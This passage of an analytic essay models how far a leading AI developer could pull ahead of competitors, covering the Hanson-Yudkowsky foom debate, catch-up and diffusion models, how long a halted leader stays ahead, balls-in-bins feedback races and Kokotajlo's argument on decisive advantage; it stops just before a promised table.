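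Charles Jones thinks steady growth may not require a heavy tail. In his model, ideas are recipes that combine ingredients, and each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. The number grows so fast that the best recipe improves at a steady percentage rate even when recipe quality follows a thin-tailed distribution. In a race, this makes a small private advantage much more reliable. Suppose one developer has all of its competitor's ingredients plus ten of its own, and each has tried every recipe its ingredients allow. The first developer has tried 1,024 times as many recipes, so it almost certainly holds a better one. But with an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, so a developer with 1,000 ingredients would be only about 1% ahead of a competitor with 990.

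### Hanson and Yudkowsky on large and small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about how uneven AI progress is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published their early exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous rise in the capability of a single AI system.

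In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson says he expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world. The main reason he sees for expecting one project to race ahead is that AI progress might be unusually "lumpy", arriving in a few large packages instead of many small ones. He says research has found that most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements, and that computer science has so far followed this pattern. He grants exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

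Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, offered DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to Hanson's view. As Yudkowsky understood that view, a single laboratory should not get far ahead, because adapting AI to a new task takes many components that a whole market develops and sells. AlphaGo Zero needed few such components. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself and passed the human level within three days, although it discarded human knowledge of the game and had a simpler design than its predecessor. Yudkowsky thought that if others could not reproduce it, the reason was either Google's specialised chips or DeepMind's skill in using ideas that were already public. He also emphasised how fast the program had improved without redesigning itself, since self-improvement had been most of his original case for foom.

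Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size. He conceded that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. Kokotajlo later suggested possible examples in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He thought much of the argument also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power to beat more specialised programs. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson agreed that AlphaGo, the earlier program, was a lump, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He compared this record to the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement.

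In Kortum's search model, a developer uses only its best idea, so a thousand lesser ones add nothing. Hanson instead considers improvements that build on one another, and points out that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work. If improvements add up and their sizes follow a power law with α above 1, the largest makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total as they accumulate, and the gap between two equal developers shrinks relative to their total progress. If α is below 1, a single discovery can still outweigh most of the rest. The dispute is partly about α, but also about whether AI capability is closer to the sum of a developer's improvements or to the largest one.

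Historical evidence gives Hanson some support. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reported that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare. It had verified around five but had not finished looking. It excluded cases where a measure first rises from zero, which is how a new kind of machine would appear. If nobody could copy an advance of that size, its discoverer would be ten years ahead, so such advances could matter greatly even if they are rare.

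### Can citations settle the dispute?

In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed a test based on citations. More important papers receive more of them, so if recent machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers.

His evidence was about science in general. He quoted a 2018 review in *Science* reporting that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution of citations follows nearly the same curve in most fields. He expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern, but the post gave no separate count for it. In the 2019 interview he again relied on the general pattern, adding that the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations.

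Hanson acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely. However, the review also described a model in which papers gain citations partly because they already have many, which could produce similar curves in fields whose discoveries differ greatly in size. Citations also miss any advance that a company keeps secret.

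*Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki about AI, questions whether the test bears on the dispute. Citations are very unequal, so even an ordinary degree of lumpiness might let one project jump ahead. The curve Hanson quoted is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the citations follows a normal distribution. If the quality of ideas had the same shape, with a standard deviation of 1 for its natural logarithm, two equal developers in the search model would typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 trials each and 1.2 after a million. Hanson could reasonably call those leads modest, but they depend on treating citations as a measure of quality, which is in doubt.

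The wiki's other objection is that many small insights could accumulate with little visible effect until one of them completes a working system. A commenter under Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which yielded 22 kilotons although none of the many earlier improvements had produced any explosion. This objection is harder to answer with citation data, because the developer that completed such a system first would make a sudden jump even if no single paper stood out.

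Even with steady innovation, a few AI systems could come to dominate. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks, where one large system does many jobs more efficiently than separate services could. The researcher Eric Drexler expects many specialised services, but his critics think such efficiencies could be strong. Hanson answers that people have long overestimated how large unregulated firms would become.

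### How soon others matched large advances

Two AI releases since 2022 look like large advances. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra eleven months later and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

The second was o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and other developers soon released reasoning models too.

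| Date | Developer and model | Days after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI, full version of o1 | 84 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

A company could release a reasoning model without matching o1, and the first previews were weaker than the full version. R1 is the strongest candidate for a match. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the same mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for the full o1, though it remained behind on graduate-level science questions. On mathematics, OpenAI's public lead lasted a little over four months from o1's preview, or about six weeks from its full release. OpenAI had been working on the method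 before September 2024, so its lead in the technique was longer.

Not every advance spread so quickly. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, and OpenAI did not release a model with the same capacity until April 2025. OpenAI may have thought matching it was less urgent, so the fourteen-month gap may overstate how hard it was to copy.

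OpenAI's o1 may well have been a large advance, but within six months several other developers had released models that used the same broad technique. That is hard to explain if each developer was drawing ideas independently from a vast pool. Independent search could explain one developer catching up quickly. If two equal developers had been searching separately, with effort growing fivefold a year, the follower would have had about a 28% chance of overtaking the leader within 130 days, but it would have done so by finding a different and better idea.

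## How does catching up limit a leader's advantage?

A follower can learn from the leader instead of discovering everything itself. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's outputs. Even if the leader is very secretive, its product releases show followers that an advance is possible.

The simplest model of catch-up again assumes that all breakthroughs are equally hard. Whichever developer is behind makes breakthroughs *c* times as fast as the one in front, where *c* is the catch-up advantage. When the two are level, neither has anything to copy, so their rates are equal.

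### A constant catch-up advantage

When one developer is ahead, the leader makes the next breakthrough with probability 1/(1 + *c*) and the follower with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 2, the follower makes two of every three breakthroughs on average. As with harder breakthroughs, the average gap in a long race follows from the balance between moves that widen it and moves that narrow it.

From a tie, the next breakthrough always opens a gap of one step, and a one-step gap then closes with a chance of *c*/(1 + *c*). One-step gaps are therefore (*c* + 1)/*c* times as common as ties. After that, each gap is only 1/*c* times as common as the gap one step narrower. So if ties have a weight of 1, a gap of *k* steps has a weight of (*c* + 1)/*c*^*k*. The weights of all the gaps add up to (*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1), and adding the tie brings the total to 2*c*/(*c* − 1). Multiplying each gap by its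 weight and adding the results gives *c*(*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1)². Dividing that by the total weight gives the average gap, counted at breakthroughs:

average gap = (c + 1) / (2(c − 1))

| Catch-up advantage | Breakthroughs that leave a tie | Average gap | Breakthroughs that leave a gap of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5% | 10.5 steps | 65% |
| 1.25 | 10% | 4.5 steps | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 steps | 5% |
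| 3 | 33% | 1 step | 1% |

If *c* is 1, the formula divides by zero, because the lead is then a random walk between two equal developers and never settles. The gap does settle for any *c* above 1, but a very small advantage takes a very long time to matter. If *c* is 1.01, the average gap is about 100 steps. Two equal developers would need more than 15,000 breakthroughs between them to open a gap that wide by chance, which would take about 4,000 years at two breakthroughs a year each.

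Catch-up also makes the lead switch between developers more often. Over 400 breakthroughs, two equal developers that learn nothing from each other swap places seven or eight times on average. With a catch-up advantage of 1.25 they swap about 20 times, and with an advantage of 2 they swap about 50 times.

Unlike rising difficulty, catch-up shortens the time lag. Suppose a leader makes two breakthroughs a year and is ten ahead, a lag of five years. Without catch-up, an equally skilled follower would stay five years behind on average, however hard the research became. If *c* is 2, the follower makes four breakthroughs a year, gains two a year on the leader and draws level after about five years. If *c* is 1.25, it needs about twenty. The two effects can also combine. If each breakthrough takes twice the effort of the last, and the follower can complete each step twice as fast as the leader did,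 the average gap falls from about one step to three-quarters of a step.

Catching up limits the gap only if it outweighs any difference in skill. Suppose one developer is *s* times as fast as the other when they are level, and copying makes whichever is behind *c* times as fast. If *s* is at least *c*, the gap grows without limit, because the weaker developer can't gain on the stronger one even by copying. If *s* is smaller than *c*, the gap settles, but it is wider than between equals and the stronger developer is usually ahead. When *s* is 2 and *c* is 3, the stronger developer is ahead after 69% of breakthroughs, level after 21% and behind after 10%. The average gap is 2.2 steps, compared with one step between equals.

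*R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) finds a similar pattern in a model where two firms choose their research effort and one has lower research costs. The model limits the gap between them to two steps, with automatic catch-up at that limit. In the long run, the firm with lower research costs is ahead 82% of the time, level 13% of the time and behind 4% of the time.

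### Other ways to model the follower

The average lead is a little smaller when taken over time than over breakthroughs. This is because the next breakthrough takes longer to arrive during a tie, when neither competitor is moving at the follower's faster rate. Balázs, Rácz and Tóth (2011), in *Modeling Flocks and Prices*, solved the same two-competitor model in continuous time, with goats in a herd and sellers setting prices as their examples. Their time average is 2*c*/(*c*² − 1), which is 1.33 steps if *c* is 2 and 0.75 if *c* is 3.

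The same paper covers a case in which the follower's advantage grows with the gap, as it does when each breakthrough is twice as hard as the last. Wide gaps are then much rarer. About one breakthrough in 20 leaves a gap of five or more steps when the advantage is constant at 2, compared with about one in 3,000 when the difficulty doubles each time.

Few of these results extend easily to more than two competitors. Balázs and colleagues could not find the distribution of gaps even for three. For a very large number, they found that the distribution of positions can keep its shape as the group moves forward, if those behind jump more often and jump lengths follow an exponential distribution. This suggests that catching up can keep many competitors close together, but an AI race with a handful of serious competitors falls between the cases they could solve, which were two competitors and a very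 large number.

A follower may not need to repeat every step the leader took. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) assumes that a firm must catch up before it can take the lead, but that a single innovation is enough to catch up, however far behind it is. Under this rule, the gap between two developers does not keep growing, even if both make breakthroughs at the same rate. Whatever the size of the lead, the next breakthrough is equally likely to add a step to it or to erase it, and the gap averages one and a third steps over time. This rule fits a follower that can start from the leader's latest published method better than one that has to rebuild every earlier version.

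Being behind may instead make progress harder. Piazza and Zheng, in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, assume that innovation costs a follower more the further behind it is, because overtaking an advanced leader may mean paying to use its patented knowledge. In the step model, this means a catch-up advantage below 1, and the leader pulls away. So catch-up keeps competitors close only in fields where a follower can learn what the leader knows for less than the leader spent to discover it.

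### When followers copy a share of the gap

With a constant *c*, a follower twenty steps behind moves no faster than one a single step behind, although it has far more to copy. Economists usually let the speed of learning depend on the size of the gap instead. The idea goes back to *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), in which Nelson and Phelps tried to explain part of the value of education. They noted that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new techniques earlier, and suggested that education speeds up the spread of technology.

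Their first model simply put the technology in use a fixed number of years behind the best available, with a shorter delay where people had more education. They found this unsatisfactory, because the delay ought to depend on how much money people could make from the techniques they had not yet adopted. In their second model, the technology in use, *A*, improves each year by a share δ of its distance from the best available technology, *T*:

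dA/dt = δ × (T − A)

If the best technology improves by a steady percentage each year, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate and stays a constant percentage behind. Suppose the best technology improves by 2% a year and users close 10% of the gap each year. The best technology then ends up 20% better than the technology in use, which puts users about nine years behind. If users close 20% of the gap each year, the difference falls to 10% and the delay to just under five years. If the best technology stops improving, the gap shrinks towards zero.

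Nelson and Phelps were describing people who adopt technology, so their follower does no research of its own. A competing AI developer does, and its research adds a second term. Let *a* be the speed at which the follower would advance by its own research alone, and let δ be the diffusion rate, now measured per month:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap

Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed *v*. The gap then changes by *v* − *a* − δ × gap each month. If the gap is small, the follower copies little and the gap widens. If it is large, the follower copies a lot and the gap narrows. It stops changing when the two sides balance:

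settled gap = (v − a) / δ

The leader covers this distance in (*v* − *a*)/(δ*v*) months, so the follower's time lag is

settled time lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

Copying can limit a leader's advantage without removing it. Say the leader gains one point a month, while the follower gains half a point from its own research and, by copying the leader, another 10% of the gap between them. The gap settles at five points, where copying adds half a point a month and both advance at the same speed. The follower is then five months behind. If the follower starts 12 points behind, it initially gains 1.7 points a month, and the gap falls to about 7.1 points after a year and 5.6 after two. If the two start level, the gap grows toward five points.

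Since 1 − *a*/*v* can't be more than 1, the lag never settles above 1/δ. A follower that closes 10% of the gap each month ends up at most ten months behind, even if it does no research of its own. This limit doesn't depend on how fast the leader moves. If both developers doubled the speed of their own research, the gap in points would double and the lag would stay the same. The calculation assumes that the leader moves at a constant speed. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap in points can keep growing.

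### How long a halted leader stays ahead

If the leader stops completely, perhaps because its government has ordered a pause, the follower's own research still closes a fixed number of points each month. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it contributes less each month. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan derives how long the follower needs to catch up.

The gap, *G*, now shrinks by *a* + δ*G* each month. This is δ times the quantity *G* + *a*/δ, and because *a*/δ is constant, that quantity shrinks at exactly the rate δ. After *t* months it is e^(−δ*t*) times its starting value. The follower draws level when *G* reaches zero and only *a*/δ remains. By then the quantity has fallen by a factor of 1 + δ*G*/*a*, where *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt. Let *u* stand for δ*G*/*a*, which is the ratio of copying to own research at that moment. Then

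catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

In the worked case, copying and the follower's own research each add half a point a month at the time of the halt, so *u* is 1 and the catch-up time is ln 2 divided by 0.1, or 6.9 months. This is longer than the original five-month lag because copying slows as the gap shrinks. At its initial speed of one point a month, the follower would close the five-point gap in five months. But after three months the gap is 2.4 points and copying adds only about a quarter of a point a month, and after five months the follower is still 1.1 points behind.

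If the gap had settled before the halt, 1 + *u* equals *v*/*a*, and the catch-up time is ln(*v*/*a*)/δ. The table uses this formula for followers that all close 10% of the gap each month but differ in how much research they do themselves.

| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's speed | Share of its progress that comes from copying | Time lag before the halt | Catch-up time after the halt |
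|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.0 months | 1.1 months |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 months | 6.9 months |
| 20% | 80% | 8.0 months | 16.1 months |
| 5% | 95% | 9.5 months | 30.0 months |
| None | 100% | 10.0 months | Never draws level |

A follower that depends heavily on copying looks fairly close while the leader is moving but takes a long time to catch up once the leader stops. The lags of the followers in the third and fourth rows differ by only six weeks, but their catch-up times differ by fourteen months. A follower's lag alone is therefore not enough to tell how long the leader could safely pause.

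A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. Gan shows that it keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, because the follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows, and nothing once the two are level. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it. In the worked case, the threshold is half a point a month. A leader that slows from one point a month to 0.6 stays ahead, but the gap shrinks towards one point. If it then stopped, the follower would catch up in less than two months, instead of 6.9. A leader that slows to 0.4 points a month is overtaken after about 18 months.

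In these equations, a leader that is overtaken never copies the new leader, so it keeps falling further behind. A real former leader would presumably learn from its competitor, as in the step model, where whoever is behind gains the advantage. So the equations are more reliable for estimating how soon a follower would catch up than for predicting what would happen afterwards.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

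Gan sets up his model so that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that halted. With these inputs, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at the start. The 81% comes from fitting the model to the two inputs, and nobody has measured it.

The inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing American AI companies by law. Responding to the objection that such laws would let China win the race, the group said that the United States appeared to be about four to eight months ahead in capability, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted. It expected catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that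 Americans discovered. It also expected a slowdown in the United States to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less valuable algorithms to steal.

This follows the same reasoning as the model, in which a follower that relies on copying slows down when there is less to copy. But the year is the group's judgement, and the post includes no calculation for it. The group called its proposals tentative and had spent "the better part of a week" on them. Gan's calibration assumes the year, so it is not independent support for it.

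The share of progress that comes from copying also varies widely within the group's own range. Gan uses the formulas for steady speeds to work backwards from a twelve-month catch-up time.

| Time lag before the halt | Share of the follower's progress from copying | Share of the gap it closes each month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | About 24% |
| 6 months | 80% | About 13% |
| 8 months | 58% | About 7% |

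With a lag of four months, the follower would do almost no effective research of its own, while with a lag of eight months it would do more than 40% of the work itself. The result is just as sensitive to the catch-up time. If the lag were six months and the follower needed eight months to catch up instead of twelve, copying would account for about 45% of its progress.

### How strong is the follower's own research?

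The calibration can make copying this important only if the follower's own research is very weak, an implication that is easier to compare with what people know about real developers. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer with 1.7% of the leader's computing power would reach that 13%. The leader could cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to just under 1% and still never lose the lead.

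Any serious competitor probably has more than 1.7% of the leader's computing power. A follower with 10%, used equally well, would do research at 32% of the leader's speed. Gan also calculates catch-up times for stronger followers that are still six months behind, and his results imply that this follower would take between 7.6 and 9.1 months to catch up.

| Follower's research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from copying at the start | Catch-up time |
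|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the follower catches up in less time than its lag because it has as much computing power as the leader has now, and the leader made the same progress with less. So a halted leader stays ahead for longer than the follower's lag only if the follower depends enough on copying. The twelve-month figure could still be right for a follower with plenty of computing power if it used that power badly or mostly to serve customers. Otherwise, a year looks too long for a six-month lead in this model.

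### What lengthens or shortens the catch-up time

A government that wanted more time could try to weaken the follower's research, for example by restricting its access to chips, or reduce copying by protecting its own companies' secrets. In the formulas, the effect of these measures depends on when they begin. Suppose that in the worked case they begin when the leader halts, with a gap of five points. Halving the diffusion rate then lengthens the catch-up time from 6.9 months to 8.1. Halving the follower's own research lengthens it to 11.0, because that research closes most of the last part of the gap.

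If either measure had started early enough for the gap to settle again before the halt, the catch-up time would be 13.9 months. By the halt, less copying would have doubled the gap to ten points, and weaker research would have widened it to 7.5. In Gan's full calibration, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Those simulations start from the same gap, so they leave out the extra lead that an earlier restriction would have built up.

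The formulas don't describe theft well because they treat copying as a gradual process that slows as the gap closes. A follower that stole the leader's latest AI model could close most of the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious possibility, because American companies' security is far from good enough to keep out a determined state. China might then obtain superhuman systems soon after American companies built them, however long the lead had been. The group therefore suggests that a slowdown could lengthen the American lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, if companies used the time to improve their security.

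The time a follower needs to catch up can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. Gan considers an agreement under which both countries stop improving their AI but continue to install chips. Computing power doubles every six months, so the potential speed of research doubles every year. If the follower secretly restarts its programme on the first day, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. Inspectors who compared the two countries' best models would find the same gap on all three dates.

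A leader that is overtaken can still win the race. In one case that Gan describes, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it after about twelve. The follower then has nobody to copy, so it continues at the speed of its own research. The leader restarts with three years' worth of extra chips and, less than four months after restarting, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. But this recovery depends on the model's calibration, which sets the follower's research speed at 13% of the leader's. A follower with faster research of its own would get much further ahead in the remaining two years of the pause, and might finish before the leader restarted.

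## When does a lead grow without limit?

A follower that can copy the leader moves faster than it would alone, but the leader may attract better researchers and more investment, or use its superior AI to build the next model. Whether the developers stay close depends on which of them gains more from its position.

In the step model, suppose that being ahead multiplies a developer's rate of breakthroughs by *a*, and being behind multiplies it by *c*. The two developers are equally skilled, breakthroughs don't get harder, and neither has an advantage when they are level.

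### The chance that the follower never catches up

Let *q* be the chance that a follower one step behind eventually draws level. It makes the next breakthrough with probability *c*/(*a* + *c*), which closes the gap at once. Otherwise the leader goes two steps ahead, and the follower has to close one step and then another. It has a chance *q* of closing each, so its chance of closing both is *q*². Therefore

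q = c/(a + c) + q² × a/(a + c)

This equation has two solutions, 1 and *c*/*a*. If *a* is no greater than *c*, the follower is certain to draw level eventually. If *a* is greater than *c*, the lead tends to grow and the smaller solution applies, so

chance that the follower never draws level = 1 − c/a

From *k* steps behind, the chance is 1 − (*c*/*a*)^*k*.

| Multiplier for leading | Multiplier for trailing | Follower never draws level from one step behind | From five steps | From ten steps | Average number of further ties, starting from a tie |
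|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1 | 9% | 38% | 61% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 17% | 60% | 84% | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 1 |

Whenever *a* exceeds *c*, the developers tie only a limited number of times before one pulls ahead permanently. Since they are equally skilled, luck decides which one. A later observer would see one developer making breakthroughs at a much higher rate and might well attribute this to greater skill.

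A developer can lead permanently without ending up overwhelmingly ahead. If *a* is 2, *c* is 1 and each developer makes two breakthroughs a year when they are level, the leader makes four a year and the follower two. Each year the gap grows by two steps and the time lag by six months, but the leader's capability settles at twice the follower's.

A fixed bonus for leading also eventually stops widening the gap if each breakthrough is harder than the last. Suppose each one takes 14% more effort, as each doubling of chip density did. A leader with a twofold bonus then gains ground until it is a little over five breakthroughs ahead. At that point, the follower's next breakthrough takes half as much effort as the leader's, which cancels the bonus. The gap keeps growing only if the bonus grows too.

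### When progress depends on a developer's own level

AI that helps with research could provide such a growing bonus. In the simplest model, a developer that has made *n* breakthroughs makes the next at a rate proportional to *n*^*p*, where *p* is the feedback exponent. If *p* is 0, past success makes no difference, and if *p* is 1, a developer with twice as many breakthroughs is twice as fast. This model is Charles Jones's production function with constant effort and added randomness, and *p* corresponds to his φ.

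Mathematicians call this model balls in bins with feedback. *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, by Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, describes balls thrown one at a time into two bins. The chance that a bin receives the next ball is proportional to the *p*th power of the number of balls it already holds. The paper was motivated by competition between products, such as the VHS and Betamax video formats, where customers prefer what others already use. *A probabilistic model for establishment of neuron polarity*, by Khanin and Khanin (2000), uses an equivalent model for young nerve cells, in which one of several similar branches grows into the long fibre called the axon and the rest stop growing. In an AI race, the bins represent developers and the balls represent breakthroughs.

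The theorem that covers all the cases has thresholds at one-half and one. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, traces it mainly to Khanin and Khanin. Drinea and her colleagues had separately worked out how the two shares behave.

| Feedback exponent | Who leads in the long run | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | The lead never stops changing hands | Tends to 1 |
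| Above 1/2 and below 1 | One developer eventually leads for good | Tends to 1 |
| Exactly 1 | One developer eventually leads for good | Settles at a value that depends on early luck |
| Above 1 | One developer makes all but a finite number of the breakthroughs | Grows without limit |

The proof relies on a trick that Oliveira credits to the mathematician Herman Rubin. Each developer is treated as working in isolation with its own clock, rather than the model determining which developer makes the next breakthrough. The order of breakthroughs has exactly the same probabilities either way. So the model needs no competition for customers or staff, and two laboratories that never interact would show all of these patterns.

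With separate clocks, we can compare the dates on which the developers reach their *n*th breakthrough. If time is measured so that a developer with one breakthrough waits a year on average for the next, the average wait after *n* breakthroughs is 1/*n*^*p* years, and luck adds a variance of 1/*n*^(2*p*) to the date of the next one. If *p* is above one-half, these variances add up to a finite total, so luck has less and less influence and the difference between the developers' dates settles at some number of months, leaving one developer permanently ahead. If *p* is one-half or less, the total variance has no limit, and the difference keeps crossing zero.

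When *p* is above 1, the average waits between breakthroughs add up to a finite time. If *p* is 2, they are 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9 of a year and so on, for a total of about 1.64 years. A developer would therefore make infinitely many breakthroughs in a finite time, and the first to do so would have an infinite lead, because the other would have made only finitely many by then. No laboratory can do this, so the model must stop applying before then. It still describes how a leader could make most of its progress in a period too short for the follower to respond.

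Early luck strongly affects the outcome of these races. If *p* is 1 and each developer starts with one breakthrough, every final split is equally likely. The median ratio of leader to follower is 3, and in one in five races the leader ends up with more than 90% of the breakthroughs. If *p* is 2, a formula from Drinea and colleagues gives each developer a 27% chance of making every breakthrough after the start, so in more than half of races one developer never makes a second.

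A small lead is harder to overturn once both developers have made many breakthroughs. If one has 55 and the other 45, the developer in front has about a 67% chance of being the permanent leader when *p* is 0.6, 84% when *p* is 1 and 96% when *p* is 2. Oliveira and Spencer (2018), in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, prove that for any *p* above one-half, the chance that a follower with a given minority share becomes the permanent leader falls exponentially as the total number of breakthroughs grows. If *p* is 1 and the follower has 40% of the breakthroughs, its chance is 25% after ten breakthroughs in total, 2% after a hundred and less than one in a billion after a thousand.

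### How much do the thresholds matter in practice?

The theorem describes a race that never ends, but a real race could end before the predicted long-run behaviour appeared. Oliveira calculated how long a leader stays ahead when *p* is one-half or less, where the follower is certain to overtake it eventually. Suppose the leader has made 60% of the breakthroughs so far. If the total so far were twice as large and the leader's share were the same, the typical number of further breakthroughs before the follower overtakes would be 4 times as large when *p* is 0, 8 times when *p* is 1/4 and 64 times when *p* is 0.4. A leader could therefore stay ahead for longer than matters in practice, even in a race that the theory classes as balanced.

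Exponents slightly above 1 are just as misleading, because a race heading for total dominance could look competitive throughout. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (2018), also by Oliveira, reports that the chance of the eventual loser still holding a sizeable share after *n* breakthroughs falls in proportion to *n*^(1−*p*). If *p* is 2, doubling the number of breakthroughs halves that chance. If *p* is 1.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many breakthroughs.

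The results also hold for more than two developers, because the breakthroughs that go to any given pair follow the same rule as in a two-developer race. The rate does not have to be an exact power of *n* either. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends the results to feedback that is itself partly random, where the test is still whether the waits and their variances have finite sums.

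The threshold at one-half depends on how an evaluator divides progress into breakthroughs. So far, each breakthrough has added a fixed amount to capability. Suppose each one instead raised capability by a fixed percentage. If φ were below 1, successive breakthroughs would come more slowly, and the lead would never stop changing hands. If φ were exactly 1, the lead would follow the same random walk as it does for two equal developers with constant rates. If φ were above 1, one developer would still pull away, so the threshold at 1 holds under both definitions of a breakthrough.

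### Copying from a leader that grows exponentially

In the balls-in-bins model, a follower learns nothing from the leader. The opposite case is a follower that only copies. Suppose the leader's level *L* grows exponentially at a continuous rate *g* a year, and the follower's level *F* rises at a yearly rate of δ times the gap, *L* − *F*. This is the diffusion equation of Nelson and Phelps, applied to much faster growth.

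The follower grows at the percentage rate δ × (*L*/*F* − 1). The capability ratio settles when this equals the leader's growth rate, which gives

L/F = 1 + g/δ

Over a time lag, the leader multiplies its level by exactly this ratio, so

time lag = ln(1 + g/δ) / g

The next table uses a diffusion rate of 1.2 a year, or about a tenth of the gap each month.

| Growth rate *g* | The leader's level after a year | Capability ratio | Time lag |
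|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as high | 1.1 | 9.6 months |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.8 | 7.3 months |
| 3 | 20 times | 3.5 | 5.0 months |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 9.3 | 2.7 months |

When growth speeds up from a rate of 1 to a rate of 10, the follower's time lag shrinks, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's becomes much larger. If growth kept accelerating, the ratio would rise without limit while the lag shrank towards zero.

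This result weakens if diffusion also speeds up or if the follower does its own research. If diffusion became ten times as fast, the ratio would stay at 1.8 and the lag would fall to about three weeks. Faster growth widens the ratio only if diffusion speeds up by a smaller factor. If the follower's research alone would make its level grow at a rate *h*, the ratio settles at 1 + (*g* − *h*)/δ. With *g* at 10 and *h* at 8, the ratio is 2.7 instead of 9.3, and if the two rates are equal, copying eventually erases the lead.

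### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

The difference between a lead in time and a lead in capability decided Kokotajlo's debate with his critics and his later reassessment of his own argument. His 2019 essay argued that an advantage that required a thirty-year lead in the industrial era might require a lead of only four months to three years during a transition to advanced AI. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he gave the rest of the reasoning, which was that leads of that length are already fairly common in technology, so a project that has one when the transition starts only has to keep it for a few years.

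He had expected keeping a lead to be fairly easy, because a leading project can keep its discoveries secret, attract talent and investment, and lobby for regulations that hinder competitors, while spies would have only a few years to steal its discoveries. But he came to think he had missed a much larger effect. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

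Kokotajlo explained this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. This represents a race in which every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the lag in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for public discoveries, which every project can use.

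Suppose public ideas reach every project at once, and each project makes its own discoveries at a rate proportional to its total stock of ideas. If a share *s* of the leader's progress comes from its own research, the gap in ideas grows by a factor of *m*^*s* by the time the field is moving *m* times as fast. The time lag is the gap divided by the speed, so it changes by a factor of *m*^(*s*−1). The table starts from a lead of one year.

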